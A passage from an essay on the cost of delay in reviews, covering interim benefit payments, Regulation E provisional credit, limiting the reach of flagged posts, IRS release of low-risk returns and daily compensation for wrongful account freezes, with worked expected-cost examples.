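Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, predicted that agencies would respond to the ruling by investigating people more thoroughly before paying them anything. The wait would then move to new applicants, who have no payments to continue. Some recipients could also ask for a hearing they expect to lose, just to be paid for longer.

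Congress later let disability recipients in Eldridge's position choose to receive payments while they appeal. If they lose, the agency can ask for the money back, though it can waive the debt in some cases. The risk of repayment discourages hopeless appeals, but it may also lead a cautious person with a good case to refuse the payments.

### Credit while the bank investigates

An American who finds an unauthorised transfer on their bank statement has a similar protection. It comes from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the rule that implements it, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* explains. The bank has ten business days to investigate, or 20 if the account is new. According to America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E*, it can generally take up to 45 days if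 it provisionally credits the customer, who can then pay the rent while the bank investigates.

If the bank finds no error, it can take the credit back. It must explain its finding in writing within three business days and tell the customer about their right to request the documents it used, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*. To protect the customer from a sudden overdraft, it must also either give five business days' notice before it removes the money, or remove it immediately but honour the customer's cheques and regular payments for five business days without charging for an overdraft.

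The bank bears the cost of the wait, which is small if the claim is honest. Lending $1,000 for a month at 5% a year costs about $4. The larger risk is that a customer disputes a genuine purchase, withdraws the credited money and disappears. The bank therefore has a reason to investigate the most doubtful claims first. This does little harm to honest customers, who already have their money.

Banks can also avoid paying provisional credit. They may require a customer who complains by phone to confirm in writing within ten business days, and they owe no credit if the confirmation doesn't arrive, as Wolters Kluwer's *Billing Error Procedures* explains. The customer also has to say that something is wrong, and only asking whether a payment went through doesn't start the process, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error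 Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have found some banks paying credit they owed late, without interest or not at all.

The rule covers money that has left an account by mistake or theft. It doesn't help a customer whose bank has frozen their money on suspicion, although that customer may be just as short of cash. Extending the rule to these customers would be harder, because a bank that credits a suspected thief for the frozen sum has in effect released the money. A small advance for food and rent would limit that risk.

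### Showing a post to fewer people

A platform can leave a doubtful post up but stop recommending it until somebody has reviewed it. In 2025 Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, proposed that platforms should do this with posts that show signs of being illegal. One of its examples was the riots that followed the Southport murders in 2024. Ofcom's consultation closed in October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications additional safety measures for online platforms*.

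Under such a rule, an author's followers might still see a post, but the platform wouldn't push it to strangers. This sounds like a fair compromise, but it is only sometimes better than hiding the post or leaving it alone. Suppose a limited post gets a share *s* of its usual views, and harm and benefit are both proportional to views. Then

expected harm of limiting = *s* × (expected harm of leaving it up) + (1 − *s*) × (expected harm of hiding it).

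This is a weighted average of the other two, so it can't be lower than both. The platform would do at least as well by choosing the less harmful of the two.

Limiting a post is the best choice only if it prevents a larger share of the harm than it takes from innocent authors. Suppose half of the flagged posts are harmful. Leaving a harmful post up for a day does 10 units of harm, and so does hiding an innocent one. Either policy then does 5 units of harm per post on average. If limiting prevents 80% of the harm from harmful posts but costs innocent authors only 40% of what hiding would, the average is

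½ × 10 × 0.2 + ½ × 10 × 0.4 = 3 units.

That may be realistic for a rumour during a riot. Most of the danger comes from strangers passing it on, and a local reporter mainly wants to reach people who already follow local news. It is much less likely for an intimate image, because the poster's followers may include people who know the person shown. For such images, the Oversight Board's advice to hide severe violations during review makes more sense.

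The author may never learn that the platform has limited a post, and so can't complain, which leaves the platform little reason to review it. Telling the author would help. The platform could also recommend the post as if it were new once a reviewer clears it, because lifting the limit after people have lost interest achieves almost nothing. There is little public evidence on how well such limits work.

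### Releasing cases without a full review

In the 2023 to 2025 processing years, the US tax agency released low-risk returns from the queue each week without an identity check, almost 634,000 in total. Honest filers in this group got their refunds sooner, and the agency's employees had fewer cases to settle.

A mistaken release harms the government, which loses the refund, and the person whose name the thief used. TIGTA doesn't say how many of the released returns later proved to be thefts, but we can estimate how many would be too many.

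Suppose an honest filer would otherwise wait another five and a half weeks and lose $10 a day, or $385. In 2024 the agency protected about $22,700 per confirmed theft, if all the protected money was claimed on confirmed returns. A victim's case takes about 18 months, which at $10 a day adds roughly $5,500. A mistaken release therefore costs about $28,200, and releasing a return does less harm than holding it if the chance of theft is below

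385 / (385 + 28,200) ≈ 1.3%.

That is about a third of the rate of confirmed theft among all returns the filters selected that year. For a $3,000 refund, the limit is about 4%, so the agency should release small refunds more readily than large ones.

Thieves can exploit this if they learn what a low-risk return looks like. The agency might also relax its standard whenever the backlog becomes embarrassing. To guard against both, it could verify the filer's identity for a random 1% of the returns it was about to release. Over those three years, that would have delayed about 6,300 filers. At a theft rate of 1.3%, the sample would have contained about 80 thefts, enough for a reasonable estimate of the error rate.

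### Paying for the delay afterwards

Interest is the simplest compensation for late money, but it usually covers very little of the harm. The family that borrowed $900 while waiting four weeks for its refund paid $270 in fees, but four weeks' interest on $900 at 7% a year would be less than $5. Interest works better for a wealthy filer, whose main loss may be the interest itself.

Compensation for distress and disruption can be much larger. Richard, the New Zealand customer whose bank froze all three of his accounts, received $4,000, twice the sum in dispute. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme held that a bank can't freeze an account indefinitely and must have a process for ending the freeze. It also criticised how the bank had handled his complaint. But Richard had to complain to the ombudsman to get this money, and it didn't help his business while the accounts were frozen.

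An award on this scale gives a bank little reason to hire reviewers if most customers never claim it. If one in fifty customers whose accounts were wrongly frozen received $4,000, the bank would pay an average of $80 per wrongful freeze. A fixed award also gives the bank no reason to hurry once it owes the money. An automatic payment for each day of delay avoids both problems, as long as the bank can't pause the payments by asking for another document.

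### How a daily payment changes the cheapest choice

The online marketplace from the earlier example suspects a shop of fraud, with a 30% chance of being right. The marketplace refunds cheated buyers. If it closes an honest shop, it loses only $6 a day in commission, while the shop's owner loses $60 a day. Suppose the law makes the marketplace compensate the owner for that loss. The table shows the marketplace's expected costs when a review takes two days and an appeal against a wrongful closure takes 50 days.

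| Choice | No payment | Payment for days in review only | Payment for every day wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close automatically | **$210** | **$210** | $2,310 |
| Leave open automatically | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Refer and suspend | $229 | $313 | **$523** |
| Refer and leave open | $341 | $341 | $551 |

If the marketplace pays nothing for closing honest shops, automatic closure is still its cheapest choice. If it has to pay for every day that an honest shop is closed, including the days of an appeal, automatic closure becomes the most expensive choice. The cheapest is then to suspend the shop and ask a reviewer, which also does the least harm overall.

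A payment that covers only the days in review makes reviews more expensive for the marketplace but leaves the cost of a hasty closure unchanged, so the marketplace has even more reason to avoid human review. A law that compensates people for slow reviews therefore also has to compensate them for wrongful automatic decisions.

The full payment also gives the marketplace more reason to hire. In the earlier staffing example, one more review a day cut the number of waiting shops from 19 to about six. That extra review costs $50 a day and saves the marketplace $53 a day without the payment, or about $585 with it. Because the marketplace pays every honest shop in the queue, it also pays for the extra time each new referral makes the other honest shops wait.

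These figures assume that the marketplace pays a shop only after clearing it, so an owner with no savings might still go out of business first. Paying every suspended shop during the review would solve that problem, but some of the money would go to fraudsters. If the marketplace never got that money back, each day of suspension would cost it $64 on average, compared with $60 for letting the shop trade. It would then save money by leaving the shop open, but buyers would bear the risk. The marketplace could reduce the cost of suspension by paying part of the $60 during the review and the rest once it clears the shop. It should also base the payment on the shop's past sales, or people could open shops just to have them suspended.
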